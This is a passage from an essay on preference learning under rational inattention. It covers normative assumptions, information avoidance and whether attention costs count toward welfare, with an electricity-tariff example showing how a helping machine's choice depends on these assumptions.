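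These two people always behave identically, including when priors change, prizes grow or options are added, so none of the laboratory experiments could tell them apart. The experiments can show that people's choices follow the pattern the theory predicts. But to conclude that people who choose more accurately for larger prizes want the money, we have to assume that they aren't trying to avoid what they value.

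Two accounts of a person's preferences can make identical predictions and still call for opposite actions from a machine designed to help that person. For most scientific purposes, the choice between theories that make identical predictions doesn't matter. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* discusses two such theories in physics. No data can change their relative probability, and a physicist could use either.

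The learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which is an assumption about a person's values or rationality that observation alone can't supply. Rational inattention makes one by assuming that people try to get what they value and fall short because attention takes effort. This excludes people who seek out what they dislike or follow a fixed rule regardless of their values, but it still allows for someone who knows everything and values doing exactly what they did on each occasion. To rule that out, the learner also has to restrict the rewards it considers, for instance by assuming that a good applicant hired on Monday is worth as much as an equally good one hired on Tuesday.

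*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) assumes structure of this kind. It studies people who repeatedly choose between two options under uncertainty, and whose preferences are assumed to consist of a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. An observer can then identify the exact trade-off even if people don't decide optimally, and greater uncertainty makes this easier. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the observer starts by assuming what the decisions are about.

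Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that theories based on limited mental resources may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. They also like that these theories let us understand people as rational while leaving room for mistakes. That is a good reason to interpret people this way, but it is a judgement about how to treat them that doesn't come from their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann are more sceptical. They accept that many biases might be good uses of limited computation in the environments where our ancestors lived. But working this out looks extremely difficult, and it would assume that people's goals roughly match what evolution optimises for, which they don't.

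The assumption can still be reasonable. People constantly judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share such assumptions. A machine could use the same assumptions, as long as its designers remember that they chose them.

### People who would rather not know

Some people turn down free information, which complicates the argument's conclusion that free information would reveal what a person values. In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein review evidence that people avoid information even when it is useful and free and they have no strategic reason to stay ignorant. Examples in a Carnegie Mellon University summary include dieters who would rather not see a dessert's calorie count, and people at high risk of a disease who avoid a test that could give them a definite answer.

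Someone who values treatment a great deal may still turn down a free, effortless medical test because they dread the diagnosis even more. A learner that assumes rational inattention can easily misread this refusal. The theory implies that people turn down such a test only if no result could improve their decision, so the learner might conclude that the person doesn't value treatment.

A machine can also spare a person effort more easily than dread. It can read on the person's behalf and report the answer, but if the person dreads the answer, reporting it does the harm. A machine could suggest dishes that suit a diet without displaying calorie counts, but it could hardly arrange treatment for a disease without revealing the test result. When a person dreads the information, their fully informed choice is made in a condition they wanted to avoid, and it may be a poor guide to what would be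 good for them as they are.

### Whether effort counts

Even someone who doesn't mind knowing things may not want the option they would choose if attention were free. Consider a customer who has stayed on the same electricity tariff for years because comparing tariffs seemed like too much trouble. A machine can now do the comparing. The remaining effort is whatever it takes to live with each tariff, measured here by the money the customer would give up to avoid it:

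| Tariff | Saving per year | Yearly attention cost | Saving net of attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current tariff | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Cheaper at night | £120 | £20 | £100 |
| New price every hour | £200 | £150 | £50 |

If the machine follows the customer's actual choice, it keeps the current tariff. If it follows the choice they would make if attention took no effort, it picks the hourly tariff, because checking prices all day would then be no trouble. If it maximises reward net of effort, it picks the night tariff. An informed customer for whom checking prices still took effort would also pick the night tariff, so a designer who wants the machine to follow "the informed choice" has to specify whether that choice takes this effort into account.

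The last column assumes that having to check hourly prices makes the customer £150 worse off. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Rationalizations and Mistakes*, point out that people may act as if something had a cost without being worse off by that amount. They may exaggerate the bother, or give it too much weight because it comes before the benefit. If attention did the customer no harm, the hourly tariff would be best. If the same share of each attention cost is real, the night tariff becomes better once that share passes about 62%.

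The customer's choices look the same either way, so someone who only wants to predict them can ignore the question, as Goldin and Reck note, but someone who wants to help the customer can't. Goldin and Reck give the example of a health plan that has become worse than another in every respect, but that some people stay on. Abolishing the plan helps those people if they stay because of a bias. But if they stay because switching is a real burden, abolishing it can only hurt them, since they would already have switched if the gain were worth the trouble.

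Economists who study inattention disagree about whether to count the cost of attention as part of people's welfare. Angeletos and Sastry (2024), in *Inattentive Economies*, do count it. They prove that market outcomes are efficient however inattentive people are, if attention has a Shannon cost and markets are complete, which includes insurance against one's own errors of attention. They call the alternative paternalistic. It leaves out the cost of attention and compares people's choices with those they would have made if fully attentive, so the same economy looks full of mistakes to correct.

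A machine faces a small version of this choice whenever it can either guess what a user wants or ask. Goldin and Reck's analysis of defaults suggests that it should guess if answering is a real burden, and ask if the user is merely reluctant and would answer well. To tell which is true, its designers need evidence besides the choices themselves, such as how long people take and how they feel about the task afterwards. In the polygon experiment described earlier, estimated attention costs closely tracked the time people spent. Losing time is a real burden to most people, though the estimates could still overstate how much they mind it.
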